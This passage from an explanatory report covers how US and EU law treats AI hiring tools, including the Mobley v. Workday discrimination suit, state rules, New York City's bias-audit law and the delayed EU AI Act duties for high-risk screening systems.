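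An agency can't repeal section 703(k), though, and applicants can still sue. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that algorithms from the software company Workday discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

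*Mobley v. Workday* matters beyond Mobley's own applications because he sued the vendor. In 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools, and in 2025 it let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Claims under California's civil rights law also survived (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

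States have added their own rules. California regulations in force since October 2025 expressly apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

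New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit each year, notify candidates, and publish impact ratios, but it sets no minimum ratio. Bommasani and colleagues point to two weaknesses: employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from many employers. An audit that merged data this way could have cleared pymetrics.

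### The European Union

EU equality law already forbids treating an applicant worse because of sex or ethnic origin. The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new date and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

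A private employer's existing screener may be exempt even then. The European Union regulation applies the duties to systems in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. Replacing the underlying language model can greatly change who passes, but it isn't clear whether that would count as a significant change in design.

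Article 4a of the amendment already lets employers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article doesn't require employers to check for bias, and it doesn't authorise them to give applicants from different groups different scores.
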